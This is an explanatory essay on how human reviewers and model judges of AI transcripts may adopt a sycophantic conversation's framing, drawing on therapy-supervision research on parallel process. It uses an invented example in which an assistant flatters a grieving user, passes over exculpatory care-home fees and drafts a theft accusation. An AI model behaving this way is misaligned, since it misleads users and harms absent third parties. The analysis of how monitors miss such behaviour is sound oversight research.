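# Parallel process and the capture of reviewers who read sycophantic conversations

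## Parallel process and the task of reviewing an AI conversation

Parallel process is a term from psychotherapy supervision. It means that a pattern of relating between a therapist and a client reappears between the therapist and their supervisor, or that a pattern from supervision reappears in the therapy. Therapists have written about it since the 1950s, mostly as something a supervisor can learn from. It can also be a way for supervision to fail, when the supervisor, whose job is to look at the treatment from outside, starts behaving like someone inside it.

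People and language models now read conversations between users and AI assistants and judge how the assistant behaved, a job somewhat like the supervisor's. Some of these conversations are very long, and in some the assistant agrees with the user in most of its replies. The question is whether reading such a conversation can lead the reader to agree with the user too.

### What a supervisor does

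A clinical supervisor is a qualified practitioner with whom a therapist, often a trainee, regularly discusses cases. *Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in Health Service Psychology* (Goodyear, 2015) gives the definition of supervision that the American Psychological Association (APA) approved in 2014. It describes a collaborative relationship in which the supervisor both helps and evaluates the supervisee over time, with the goals of raising the supervisee's competence, monitoring the quality of the service, protecting the public and controlling entry to the profession. The APA's revised guidelines (2025) start from the premise that supervising is a distinct competence for which psychologists need dedicated training.

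The supervisor has to help the therapist and check on the therapist at the same time. North American licensing boards put the checking first. ASPPB's *Supervision Guidelines* (2020) list monitoring client care and ensuring the quality of practice ahead of mentoring. SAMHSA, the US government's agency for mental health and addiction services, calls supervision a "social influence process", meaning that the supervisor influences the therapist. *The Therapist from Within*, in which a therapist re-examines two anxious encounters with patients, reports that supervision added a "third reflective position" from which the therapist could reconsider first impressions of the patient. Supervision can do this only as long as the supervisor keeps an outsider's view.

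### How a pattern moves from one room to another

Suppose a client complains of being ignored at work. The therapist suggests talking to the manager, and the client replies, "Yes, but he never listens." The therapist suggests a written note, and the client replies, "Yes, but he would only forward it." After half an hour of this, the therapist has become short with the client and faintly critical. The next day, the therapist describes the case to a supervisor, who suggests asking the client what a good outcome would look like. The therapist replies, "Yes, but she won't answer questions like that." The supervisor tries more ideas and gets the same kind of reply each time. By the end of the hour, the supervisor is telling the therapist, rather sharply, to try harder.

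Without deciding to, the therapist has taken on the client's role and the supervisor has taken on the therapist's. If the supervisor notices this, their irritation is informative, because it is probably close to what the therapist felt with the client. Otherwise, the supervisor scolds the therapist, and neither of them examines how the client refuses help.

*Parallel Process* (Pollack, 1990) traces the idea to the psychoanalyst Harold Searles, who observed in 1955 that processes between patient and therapist are "often reflected in the relationship between therapist and supervisor". Searles called this the reflection process and attributed it to anxiety. In his account, when therapy touches on something that frightens the patient, the therapist feels a similar fear, copes by unconsciously identifying with the patient's defence, and then acts out that defence with the supervisor. The therapist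 may also take on the complement of the defence. For example, a therapist whose patient is accusatory may come to supervision accusing others or feeling accused.

In 1957, Hora treated the same event as a message. He argued that the therapist cannot put into words what sitting with the patient is like, and so behaves in a way that makes the supervisor feel it. In 1958, Ekstein and Wallerstein described it in terms of learning instead of illness. In their account, patient and therapist are both expected to change, which both want and fear, and each has a habitual way of avoiding the lesson. According to Pollack, Doehrman used "parallel process" in 1971 as the common name for all these descriptions.

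The pattern can travel in either direction. In the "yes, but" case it travels from therapy into supervision, which is the direction most psychoanalytic writers had in mind. It can also start with the supervisor. A supervisor who interrupts and corrects the therapist may find a week later that the therapist has begun to do the same to the client. Doehrman thought this second direction was more common.

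Writers disagree about how much of this is real. *Parallel process in supervision* (Morrissey and Tribe, 2001) cites one writer who considers parallel process inevitable and essential to supervision and another who considers it an illusion. Pollack himself ended by suggesting that patients and supervisees may behave alike simply because both come to someone for help. Only a few studies have tested the idea empirically. The term is still useful for describing what a captured supervisor would look like.

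### Reviewing a conversation with an AI assistant

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. An assistant does nothing wrong by telling a user he is right when he is, so a reviewer can't detect sycophancy by counting compliments.

Here, a reviewer is any person or model that judges a conversation it did not take part in. A monitor is a reviewer whose task is to flag conversations or actions that need attention. A model judge is a language model asked to score or classify text, a practice commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge". A language model that scans a day's conversations and flags the worrying ones is both a monitor and a model judge.

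This discussion uses one invented example throughout. A man's mother has died, and he has inherited much less than he expected. His sister managed their mother's money for the last two years, and he suspects she cheated him. He talks it over with an AI assistant for 80 turns, counting each message from either side as one turn.

At turn 4 the assistant lists ordinary explanations for a shrunken estate, such as debts, tax and the cost of care, and suggests that the user ask for the accounts. At turn 31 he mentions in passing that a letter from the solicitor lists two years of care-home fees. The assistant sympathizes about how cold the letter sounds but does not discuss the fees. At turn 46 it remarks that the sister's slow replies fit a pattern. By turn 62 it is writing about what she took from him. At turn 78 it tells him that the evidence leaves little room for doubt, praises him for seeing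 through her, and drafts a letter that accuses her of theft.

A reviewer then receives the 80 turns and must decide whether the assistant misled the user. The sensible answer is yes, because the assistant grew more certain that the sister had cheated between turn 4 and turn 78, even though the only new document, the solicitor's letter, made the innocent explanation more likely. This answer doesn't depend on whether she did cheat, which nobody in the conversation knows.

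### How far the comparison holds

The client corresponds to the user, the therapist to the assistant and the supervisor to the reviewer. *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* had clinical supervisors assess ChatGPT in the therapist's role. Two of them called the model highly skilled at tracking and reflecting the client, but all of them objected that its pacing left her too little room to explore her own situation. Experienced reviewers can therefore find fault with a fluent and attentive model. Their comments can't show whether the wording of the session influenced them, because that would require a second version of the same session in different words.

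The parallel is looser in the reverse direction, from reviewer to conversation. When a developer trains an assistant on reviewers' scores, reviewers who favor agreement can lead the assistant to agree more in later conversations.

The most serious difference between clinical supervision and transcript review is that the therapist attends both meetings. Searles's anxiety, Hora's message and Ekstein and Wallerstein's avoidance of learning all operate through a person who meets with both the client and the supervisor. The reader of a transcript usually has no live relationship with the assistant. The assistant finished its last reply before the reviewer opened the file, and nobody answers the reviewer's suggestions with "yes, but". Anything that passes from the conversation to the reviewer has to pass through the text. The clinical explanations therefore don't apply, even if the outcome looks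 the same, and something else has to explain why a reviewer ends up sharing the assistant's view of the sister. The exception is a model that judges its own answers in the session where it gave them, which is one reason to hand the transcript to a fresh context.

A case from Morrissey and Tribe shows how much depends on the therapist being part of both relationships. Louise, a trainee, was treating Mark, a successful lawyer with anxiety and depression after the end of his marriage. Her supervisor listened to a tape of a session and noticed that she sounded hesitant with him. Some weeks later, the supervisor noticed the same hesitancy when Louise discussed Mark in supervision. Louise concluded that she was afraid of saying something wrong and appearing incompetent in front of her peers and supervisor, and that Mark's professional status made her feel threatened in the same way. Morrissey and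 Tribe present this as parallel process, but Louise's fear is enough to explain her hesitancy in both settings, and Mark need not have transmitted anything. A transcript reviewer doesn't meet with anyone who took part in the conversation, so a parallel can't arise this way either.

The assistant also flatters the user, not the reviewer. The brother has reasons to enjoy being praised for seeing through his sister, because he is grieving, out of pocket and glad of an ally. The reviewer gains nothing from the compliment. In the "yes, but" case, by contrast, the therapist refused the supervisor directly. Flattery probably influences a bystander less than its target, though this is an expectation rather than a measured result.

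A transcript reviewer also sees every word of the conversation, whereas a supervisor often works from what the therapist remembers and chooses to tell. Morrissey and Tribe point out that the supervisor has no direct access to the client. This difference is smaller than the older literature suggests, because training programmes now require observation. George Mason University's *Clinical Psychology Doctoral Externships and Undergraduate Internships* requires supervisors to base part of each trainee's evaluation on direct observation, whether in the room, through a one-way mirror or live stream, or from a recording. The requirement applies even at training sites that forbid recording.

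Access to the exchange is an advantage. Louise's supervisor could compare the tape with her manner in supervision, and the reviewer of the inheritance chat can compare turn 4 with turn 78 and ask what happened in between. But the reviewer still can't see the events themselves. The sister never speaks, so the assistant had only the brother's account, and the reviewer has only that account plus the assistant's growing endorsement of it. A reviewer who receives a summary instead of the transcript loses even the advantage over the old-fashioned supervisor.

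### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

If the reviewer answers that the assistant did not mislead him, we can't tell from the verdict alone what went wrong. There are at least three quite different possibilities.

The reviewer may have missed the care-home fees because the record is long. They come up once, in half a sentence, at turn 31 of 80. A tired person skims past it, and a language model may give it too little weight among thousands of other words. Sycophancy plays no part in this explanation, since a half-sentence would be just as easy to miss in eighty turns about a faulty boiler. Pointing the reviewer to turn 31 would probably correct the verdict.

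Or the reviewer may have applied the wrong standard. This reviewer read about the fees and noticed the assistant's growing certainty, but thought the job was to judge whether the assistant was kind, whether the user seemed satisfied, or whether the letter was well written. By those standards, the assistant did fairly well. The conversation hasn't influenced this reviewer, who would have applied the same standards to any other, so better instructions would correct the error. Trained people also differ in the standards they apply. The supervisors in *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* found the model dominating, as an expert too focused on technique, and the feminist family therapists among them interpreted that as a sign of masculinity.

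The remaining possibility is that the reviewer adopted the record's framing, which includes whose account it contains, which claims go unquestioned, and what it repeats or leaves out. Here the reviewer has found turn 31 and is rightly asking whether the assistant's certainty went beyond the evidence. But the brother and the assistant have treated the theft as settled for dozens of turns, and the reviewer starts from that assumption. The care-home fees then look like the sister's excuse, and turn 78 looks like the end of a patient inquiry. In the written verdict, the reviewer refers to "the sister's deception" without an "alleged" and commends the assistant for supporting a wronged man.

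Only this failure resembles parallel process. The assistant adopted the brother's account, and the reviewer then adopted it from both of them, so a pattern in the conversation reappears in the judgement about it. Reminding the reviewer about turn 31 won't help, because they already know about it, and a clearer question won't reliably help either. A second record that states the same facts in neutral wording would expose the failure. If the reviewer reaches a different verdict on that record, the difference is a framing effect.

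This effect can also work against the assistant. A reviewer who finds the compliments cloying may condemn the whole conversation, including the sound advice at turn 4, and this reviewer is also reacting to the wording. Similarly, Searles wrote that a therapist might carry into supervision either the patient's defence or its complement.

In practice the failures also occur together. The assistant offered sympathy instead of addressing the care-home fees, and a reviewer who accepts its emphasis may overlook them too. If the same reviewer notices the fees in a neutral record of equal length, the framing contributed to the omission, even though it looks like an oversight caused by length.

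## What studies of therapy supervision show about parallel process

Therapists wrote about parallel process for half a century before researchers tested it much. In a 2010 review, *Psychoanalytic Constructs in Psychotherapy Supervision*, Watkins found 17 data-based studies of the working alliance in supervision (roughly, how well supervisor and therapist work together) but only one of parallel process. A few more studies of parallel process have appeared since. The best known reports a parallel in every test. A later study followed more therapists and found no parallel from one week to the next, but its journal has retracted it.

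### How behaviour could carry a pattern

Searles's explanation depends on the therapist unconsciously identifying with the patient, which nobody can see on a recording. Some later definitions keep this unconscious element. *Exploring Parallel Process in Supervisory and Therapeutic Processes* (Fallis, 2025) adopts one from Frawley-O'Dea and Sarnat, who think a pattern is most likely to pass between therapy and supervision when it is nonverbal and neither person is yet aware of it or has put it into words.

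The interpersonal account starts from how people behave with each other, which an observer can rate on two dimensions. Dominance runs from taking charge to deferring, and affiliation runs from warm to hostile. Each act invites a particular kind of reply, which psychologists call its complement. On dominance, the complement is the opposite behaviour, so a person who takes charge invites the other to follow, and a person who acts helpless invites instruction. On affiliation, the complement is similar behaviour, so a warm or cold act invites a reply in kind. People can respond in other ways, and a good therapist often does.

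In the "yes, but" case, the client's request for help puts the therapist in charge, and each rejection of the therapist's advice is mildly hostile. The complementary reply is more advice in a cooler tone. When the therapist behaves in supervision as the client did in therapy, the supervisor is drawn into giving the same reply.

Complementarity explains the supervisor's part rather well. The supervisor doesn't have to identify with anyone or even know how the client behaves, because most people get impatient with someone who asks for advice and then refuses it. The therapist's part is harder to explain, because complementarity predicts how a person will respond to the client, not why the therapist would start acting like her. Perhaps the therapist has just spent an hour learning how that exchange goes and repeats the client's part when it's their turn to need help. Searles would have attributed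 it to the therapist's anxiety. Researchers can test whether the therapist's behaviour matches the client's without settling why it does.

In the other direction, a client may respond by deferring to a therapist who has learned from the supervisor to take charge.

### Early evidence

Searles remarked that the reflection process takes up only a small part of supervision. If he was right, averaging over many ordinary sessions could hide it, and a study that finds it everywhere has probably measured something milder than the episodes he had in mind.

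Doehrman's 1976 study examined such episodes closely, following a few trainees through interviews, and described influence in both directions. Interviews can pick up a rare event that would be lost in average ratings. But someone has to judge whether a quarrel in supervision resembles a silence in therapy, and two long stories about the same therapist will nearly always have something in common. Doehrman's cases make the idea plausible, but they don't show how much resemblance to expect by chance.

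### Seventeen triads and a joystick

In *Are There Parallel Processes in Psychotherapy Supervision?*, Tracey, Bludworth and Glidden-Tracey (2012) set out to measure that chance level. They studied 17 supervision triads, each with a client, a therapist and the therapist's supervisor. Seven trainee therapists and three supervisors took part, so the same people appear in several triads.

Tracey and colleagues had observers rate each person's behaviour using a joystick whose axes measured dominance and affiliation, so that they could compare behaviour in therapy and supervision. If the therapist carries the client's role into supervision, the therapist's scores there should resemble the client's scores in therapy, and the supervisor's scores should resemble the therapist's scores in therapy.

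They expressed the resemblance as a dissimilarity score, D, the absolute difference between two ratings:

$$D = |x_{\text{therapy}} - x_{\text{supervision}}|$$

For the therapist and supervisor, the first term is how dominant the therapist was with the client, and the second is how dominant the supervisor was with the therapist. A D of zero means the two were equally dominant. A supervisor who is much more dominant than the therapist was and one who is much less dominant are both poor matches, so D uses the absolute value to keep their differences from canceling out.

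A small D means little on its own, because two professionals doing similar jobs will often behave alike. Tracey and colleagues therefore used a randomization test, comparing the D from sessions that belonged together with the D from sessions paired at random. The p-value is the share of random pairings that match at least as closely as the real ones.

In one of these comparisons, the D for therapist and supervisor dominance was 50.7 in the real sessions, less than a third of the 159.3 under random pairing. Only about nine in a thousand random pairings would match as closely (p = .009). Every test in the study was statistically significant.

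That is an unusually clean result for so few people. The effect may be strong. The tests may also have had much in common, since three supervisors worked with all 17 clients and one supervisor's habit could show up in several triads. A replication with new supervisors would help more than further tests on the same recordings.

The study also found that clients did better when the therapist's behaviour grew more similar to the supervisor's over the course of treatment. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a professional body, describes good outcomes as going with a resemblance in the middle of treatment. It also quotes Tracey and colleagues' possible explanation that a departure from the client's pattern may give the therapist alternatives to use in the session.

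A parallel between supervision and therapy can also help the client. In the "yes, but" case, suppose the supervisor had noticed the refusals, stopped offering advice and calmly asked what made each suggestion impossible. If the therapist then did the same with the client, supervision and therapy would again look alike, and the client would be better off. The link to outcome comes from 17 clients, though, and it could run the other way, because a therapist whose client is improving may find it easier to work as the supervisor does.

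### When two situations are simply alike

Watkins objected in 2012 that similar situations can produce similar behaviour without anything passing between them. In therapy and in supervision, one person brings a difficulty and another, with more authority, is supposed to help, so the helper tends to lead and the other to follow. Two such conversations could look parallel even if nobody in one had met anybody in the other. Pollack had ended with a similar suspicion about patients and supervisees.

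Tracey's design partly answers this by using people as their own controls. The random pairings involve the same people in the same kinds of session, so they already contain any similarity the two settings share. If supervisors are dominant only because they are supposed to lead, they should match the therapist about equally well in random and real pairings. The gap between 50.7 and 159.3 remains after accounting for that expectation and for personality, since a bossy therapist is bossy in the control sessions too.

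The design can't exclude a cause specific to one case. Louise's own fear could explain her hesitancy both with Mark and in supervision, so the two would match well. She would be less hesitant with other clients, so random pairings would match badly, and her case would count as evidence for parallel process.

Sessions can also resemble each other because of when they took place. Trainees gain confidence over a course of treatment, and their supervisors gradually give them more freedom. As a result, two sessions a few days apart will resemble each other more than two sessions months apart, even if neither influenced the other. A randomization test accounts for this only if its random pairs come from about the same stage of treatment.

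Watkins also asked whether unconscious processes were involved at all. Tracey and colleagues replied that they had found strong support for "an interpersonal conception of parallel process in supervision". That claim is narrower than Searles's, and it is the one their data can support. Joystick ratings can show that a supervisor behaved as the therapist had, but not whether the therapist had identified with the client.

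An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could train actors to play clients, randomly assign each therapist a cold or a warm client, and then rate the supervision that followed. A difference between the groups would have to come from the client, but the cold session might simply have left therapists in a worse mood.

### The retracted study of 663 weeks

In *The triadic effect* (*Journal of Counseling Psychology*, 2022, 69(2), 199–210), Gerstenblith, Kline, Hill and Kivlighan looked for parallels in a larger body of data, which covered 663 weeks of therapy by 28 trainees under 15 supervisors.

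The journal retracted the article in October 2023. According to the notice, *Retraction of Gerstenblith et al. (2022)* (2023), the University of Maryland's review board investigated and found that the data included between one and four clients who had never been asked for consent or had withdrawn it. Kivlighan and Hill requested the retraction. Gerstenblith and Kline, who were not responsible for obtaining consent, agreed to it. The Transmitter's *Investigation prompts retraction of 17 studies from now-shuttered clinic* reports that three journals retracted a total of 17 studies over research at the same Maryland clinic, and that Kivlighan was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Counseling Psychology*.

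The notice reprints the abstract and mentions no error in the analysis. Removing a few clients would probably not change a result based on 663 weeks, though only a new analysis without them could confirm that. The findings are best treated as a lead to follow up with data that clients agreed to share.

In a study by Gerstenblith and colleagues, supervisors and trainees rated their alliance with each other, and clients rated their alliance with the therapist and the quality of each session. The researchers made three kinds of comparison, only one of which tracks whether something passes between supervision and therapy.

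In comparisons between supervisors, those whose trainees rated supervision more highly also had trainees whose clients rated the therapeutic alliance more highly. But when the supervisors themselves rated supervision more highly, their trainees' clients rated the sessions better and the alliance worse.

Among trainees who shared a supervisor, those who rated the supervisory alliance more highly had clients who rated the sessions more highly. This parallel could arise without one relationship influencing the other, because an easy-going trainee may get on well with both their supervisor and their clients.

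They tested whether an unusually good week in supervision preceded an unusually good week in therapy for the same trainee, or the reverse, and found no evidence of either. This comparison matters most for parallel process because it uses each trainee as their own control, so a trainee who is easy-going every week can't produce an effect. Tracey's design does much the same, but its results supported parallel process.

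### Why behaviour and alliance may disagree

Tracey's observers rated what people did, whereas Gerstenblith and colleagues asked people how they felt about working together. Fallis uses Bordin's definition of an alliance as agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and an emotional bond. A client can say "yes, but" for an hour and still think highly of the therapist for listening. The therapist may do the same in supervision and rate that highly too. An observer would then see a striking parallel in their behavior, but the questionnaires would only show that both were satisfied with the relationships.

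An alliance score also doesn't show which role each person took. Parallel process predicts that the therapist, after acting as the helper in therapy, will act like the client in supervision. Joystick ratings can detect this change because they describe each person separately.

Clients' ratings of the alliance may also have changed too little to detect. In Fallis's thesis, these ratings at any two of three time points correlated between .84 and .91, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so clients who started out content tended to stay content. If the clients in Maryland were as steady, their ratings changed little from week to week, and part of that change was noise in how people fill in forms.

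The two results are therefore compatible, since a therapist may pick up a client's manner of behaving without the supervisory relationship getting better or worse. But the effect in Tracey's 17 triads may also have been partly luck, or have come from causes like Louise's fear, and the larger study may have found nothing because the effect is weak or absent. The obvious way to find out would be to apply both measures to the same triads over the same weeks, which nobody has done.

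### Two smaller studies of the relationship

In her doctoral thesis at Saint Paul University in Ottawa, Fallis expected a good supervisory alliance to go with a good therapeutic one. She collected ratings from clients and trainee therapists at three points, a little over two weeks apart. Her comparisons included 13 to 21 pairs.

| Alliance ratings compared | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
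| Client on therapy and therapist on supervision | −.31 | −.49* | −.28 |
| Client on therapy and therapist on therapy | .11 | −.34 | .33 |
| Therapist on therapy and therapist on supervision | .42 | .61* | .41 |

An asterisk marks a correlation significant at the 5% level. The top row is the test of parallel process, and all three of its correlations are negative: the more content clients were with their therapists, the less content the therapists were with their supervisors. The bottom row fits the theory better, but the same therapist filled in both questionnaires, and people who give generous ratings tend to give them to everyone. In the middle row, clients and therapists didn't reliably agree even though they were rating the same relationship, which should worry anyone who relies on alliance ratings.

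Fallis also used a questionnaire at the last time point to look for parallels in warmth and autonomy between therapy and supervision, and found no consistent ones. The ratings of supervision improved over the study while the clients' ratings of therapy stayed flat. If a good relationship in supervision easily carried over to therapy, the clients' ratings should have risen too, although a few weeks may be too short for that. Because the clients were at different stages of treatment, she didn't test whether changes in one relationship followed changes in the other.

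Fallis emphasizes that, at the third time point, clients who had a poor alliance with their therapist reported less distress if the therapist had a good alliance with the supervisor. The same pattern appeared for difficulties in social roles and in relationships, but none of the three results appeared at the two earlier time points. Fallis planned 42 such regressions, and at the 5% level about two in 42 will look significant by chance. The three outcomes also come from one questionnaire answered by the same clients, so they are closer to one finding than three. Even if the finding holds up, it shows supervisors making up for a weak therapeutic relationship, which is close to the opposite of reproducing it.

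*An Exploration of Supervisory and Therapeutic Relationships and Client Outcomes* (Bell, Hagedorn and Robinson, 2016) also found a negative association. Among its 88 clients, a better supervisory relationship went with worse outcomes, although a better therapeutic relationship went with better ones. This may be because therapists with struggling clients rely more on their supervisors and come to value them. That would be a sensible reaction to a hard case, and it would hide any parallel in the relationship ratings.

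### Does supervision reach the client at all?

A supervisor can influence a client through the therapist only if supervision changes therapy. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 intervention studies and pooled 13 of them in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*. They didn't test parallel process, but their results give an idea of how much supervision influences therapy.

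Hedges' g measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By this measure, supervision on average raised therapists' competence by 0.47 and the therapeutic alliance by 0.52, and lowered patients' symptoms by 0.24, but none of these averages was statistically significant. The estimates were imprecise; the 95% interval for the alliance, for example, ran from −0.24 to 1.27.

Part of the reason is that many studies compared one form of supervision with another, such as written prompts during the session with a discussion of the video afterwards. The effects were significant against passive controls (1.12 for the alliance and 0.95 for competence) but close to zero against active alternatives. Schreyer and colleagues rated only three of the randomized studies as having a low risk of bias. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (January 2026), in *Correction*, fixed a reference and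 a missing author name but did not change the results.

Supervision probably does change how therapists work, at least compared with having none. This makes it credible that supervisors influence clients through therapists, but it doesn't show that they pass on a pattern of relating. A supervisor who teaches a better way to ask questions will also improve the therapy, and that isn't parallel process. Schreyer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Keum and Wang that addresses the question more directly. It found a small positive correlation between what happens in supervision and what happens in therapy, though results varied widely between studies.

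### From supervisors to readers of transcripts

None of these studies measured whether a supervisor reached the wrong conclusion about a case. Tracey's observers rated manner, and the questionnaires covered relationships and symptoms. A supervisor can become as sharp as the therapist was and still see correctly that the client refuses help, or stay calm and accept a mistaken account of her. The reviewer's verdict is what matters in the inheritance conversation, and the supervision literature has no figure for how often a parallel leads to a wrong one.

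Complementarity, the proposed mechanism, doesn't transfer well to transcript review either, because it works between people who respond to each other and a reviewer only reads. A reviewer who opened a live chat with the assistant and asked it to defend its advice would be much closer to a supervisor's position, and might well be drawn into the exchange. If Frawley-O'Dea and Sarnat are right that patterns cross over mostly when nobody has put them into words, a written transcript is also poorly suited to transmitting them. A transcript's wording could still sway a reviewer, but the evidence for that has to come from people and models who read records.

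Watkins's objection applies to reviewers too, and it makes the claim about them harder to prove. Suppose a reviewer finishes the 80 turns convinced, like the assistant, that the sister stole the money. The assistant's growing certainty may have persuaded the reviewer, but the reviewer has also read the brother's complaints and might have believed him without any help from the assistant. If the reviewer is a language model, it may share the assistant's training and be inclined to side with whoever is telling the story. In both cases, the reviewer and the assistant would agree without one having influenced the other.

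Tracey used people as their own controls, which suggests checking how the same reviewer judges other conversations. A reviewer who excuses every assistant is lenient, and would have excused this one however it had talked to the brother. If a reviewer is usually strict about unsupported accusations but lets this accusation pass, that is some initial evidence of capture.

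## How human readers are affected by the framing of a record

A transcript reviewer never meets the brother or the assistant, so only the text can change the reviewer's mind. The inheritance conversation contains compliments, one side of a family quarrel and a repeated accusation, all from the brother's point of view. Psychologists have run experiments on each of these, nearly always without AI. Flattery is the most conspicuous of the three, but probably the one a reviewer resists best.

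### Flattery seen from outside

In psychology, ingratiation is anything a person does to make someone like them. Flattery is one form, and it tends to work. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the research and found that ingratiation slightly improves evaluations of a person's performance and has a larger effect on how much others like them. The effect also depended on whether the person judging was the target or an onlooker.

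Vonk writes in *Ingratiation* that observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, whereas its targets are less suspicious. Targets enjoy the praise and flatterers enjoy the good mood, so neither has much reason to question the other's motives.

*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) examined how observers judge a leader who does a favour for a flatterer. Across seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants, observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and they thought the leader less competent as a result. Rogers and colleagues argue that observers don't get the pleasure of the compliment, so they notice the motive behind it and assume that any sensible leader would have noticed it too.

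The reviewer of the inheritance conversation is an observer in this sense and will probably find the praise at turn 78 excessive. This research gives some support to the idea that flattery influences a bystander less than its target.

Observers' ability to recognize flattery may not carry over completely to conversations with an AI assistant. Vonk says that observers recognize flattery most easily when the flatterer depends on the target, as an employee depends on a boss. An AI assistant isn't seeking a promotion from the user, so its praise may pass for ordinary friendliness. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta looked at compliments that seem sincere and suggest that observers may well judge them positively on reflection. A reviewer who thinks the assistant is sincerely supportive might therefore overlook a good deal of sycophancy.

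Suspicion of flattery also gives reviewers only limited protection. A reviewer can wince at the compliment in turn 78 and still believe that the sister took the money, because that belief rests on the brother's story. And much of the assistant's sycophancy contains no praise. At turn 31, it sympathizes about the coldness of the solicitor's letter and passes over the care-home fees, so a reviewer looking for flattery would find none there.

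Rogers and colleagues' results also suggest that reviewers could make a mistake that has little to do with capture. The observers they studied blamed the person who fell for the flattery. A reviewer who reacts the same way may decide that the brother was foolish to believe what he heard, and go easier on the assistant, whose behaviour the reviewer was supposed to judge.

### One side of a dispute

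The sister never speaks in the inheritance conversation, and any reviewer can see that. An old experiment on legal disputes suggests that people allow for a missing side, but not enough.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students six short legal cases, two of them custody disputes between parents. The students guessed how many of 20 jurors who had read both parties' arguments had sided with the plaintiff. Some students also read both parties' arguments. The others read a paragraph of background and, for some of the cases, one party's arguments. Each student gave a best guess and a range they felt 90% sure contained the right number.

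Brenner and colleagues made it as easy as they could to correct for the missing side. In every case, the instructions reminded students that the jurors knew more than they did. The missing arguments were straightforward and easy to predict from the background. Neither party's arguments added any facts to the background, so students who read only the plaintiff's arguments had the same facts as students who read only the defendant's.

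| What the students read | Guessed votes for the plaintiff (of 20) | Width of the 90% range | Average error (share of the jury) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 0.21 |
| Background and plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 0.22 |
| Background and defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 0.18 |
| Everything | 11.3 | 11.1 | 0.18 |

The students' guesses differed by 2.8 votes out of 20 depending on whose arguments they had read. The facts were the same, so this is close to a pure framing effect. The students had no stake in the case and knew exactly what they had not been shown.

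The ranges are more worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers. Students who read one side of the story set slightly narrower ranges than students who read both, so they felt more certain. Their accuracy didn't justify this, since those who read the plaintiff's side were less accurate than the fully informed students and those who read the defendant's side were only as accurate. A likely reason for their certainty is that one party's story is consistent until it is compared with the other's. Over the six cases, the students with partial information also grew more confident, while the fully informed students grew less confident.

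If the inheritance reviewer behaves like these students, they will note that the sister has had no chance to answer, make some allowance for that, and still overestimate the case against her. The assistant's certainty at turn 78 will then look less excessive than it was, and the reviewer may well approve of it. They also won't feel unsure enough to go back and check.

The bias was largest when the two sides had equally persuasive arguments, and small when the jurors were nearly unanimous. A reviewer who has noticed the care-home fees has a good innocent explanation for the shrunken estate, and so may be harder to mislead than someone reading an evenly matched dispute. But the fees come up only once, and the brother's complaints fill much of the transcript.

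The students predicted other people's votes from arguments a paragraph or two long, which isn't quite the same as judging an assistant's behavior over 80 turns. The experiment also didn't test sycophancy itself, and Watkins's objection applies again, since the brother's account might have convinced the reviewer without the assistant's help. To find out what the assistant's agreement adds, a researcher would have to keep the brother's messages the same and change the assistant's replies.

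Brenner and colleagues also found that the bias shrank greatly when they made students rate the strength of the opponent's side, which suggests that the students could have corrected for it but didn't think to.

### The same claim again and again

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements, do something else for a while, and then rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones.

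*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect was g = 0.37, a little over a third of a standard deviation, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. For news headlines it was 0.17. The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that people find a familiar statement easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Another theory holds that repetition strengthens links between ideas in memory, so the statement seems to fit better with what a person already knows.

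In Ye and colleagues' comparison, a paraphrase seems to work about as well as an exact repetition, although only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from paraphrases. So the assistant in the inheritance conversation doesn't have to keep repeating one sentence. A remark at turn 46 that the sister's slow replies fit a pattern and a reference at turn 62 to what she took from him could both make the same accusation more familiar.

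Ye and colleagues also looked at studies that marked statements as true or false when participants first saw them. Marking a statement false reversed the effect on average. Marking it true appeared to strengthen the effect, from 0.43 without any mark to 0.70, but that difference disappeared under one method of filling in missing data. If the difference is real, a sycophantic assistant could strengthen the effect on a reviewer, because it effectively marks the brother's claims as true each time it agrees with them. With a neutral assistant, the reviewer would still read the repeated claims, but without the endorsement.

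#### Professional moderators

Reviewers read critically for a living, which might protect them from a record's framing. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested people with a similar job, content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. The 199 moderators in the first experiment, mostly from India and the Philippines, worked for TaskUs, a company that moderates for large technology firms.

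During a work shift, each moderator rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of which were false. After some questionnaires, the moderators rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, including the original 16. They judged 45.3% of the new headlines true and 48.5% of the repeated ones, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues describe this as a 7.1% increase, which is correct in relative terms.

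The effect was small, and the moderators could still distinguish true claims from false ones. Repetition raised a claim's rating by about 0.10 points on the six-point accuracy scale, while being true raised it by 0.66. Repetition alone probably won't persuade a reviewer who has good evidence against a claim. But it could change a close judgement, and a company that reviews many thousands of conversations will have plenty of those.

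The effect of repetition depended heavily on the task at first reading. In a second experiment, with 239 other TaskUs moderators, some first rated the headlines for interest, as before, and others rated them for accuracy from the start. Repetition made false headlines more believable only for the moderators who had first rated interest. Surveys of the general public in India and the Philippines showed the same pattern, as did the older studies in Ye and colleagues' analysis, where the average effect was 0.10 when participants judged truth at first exposure and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task.

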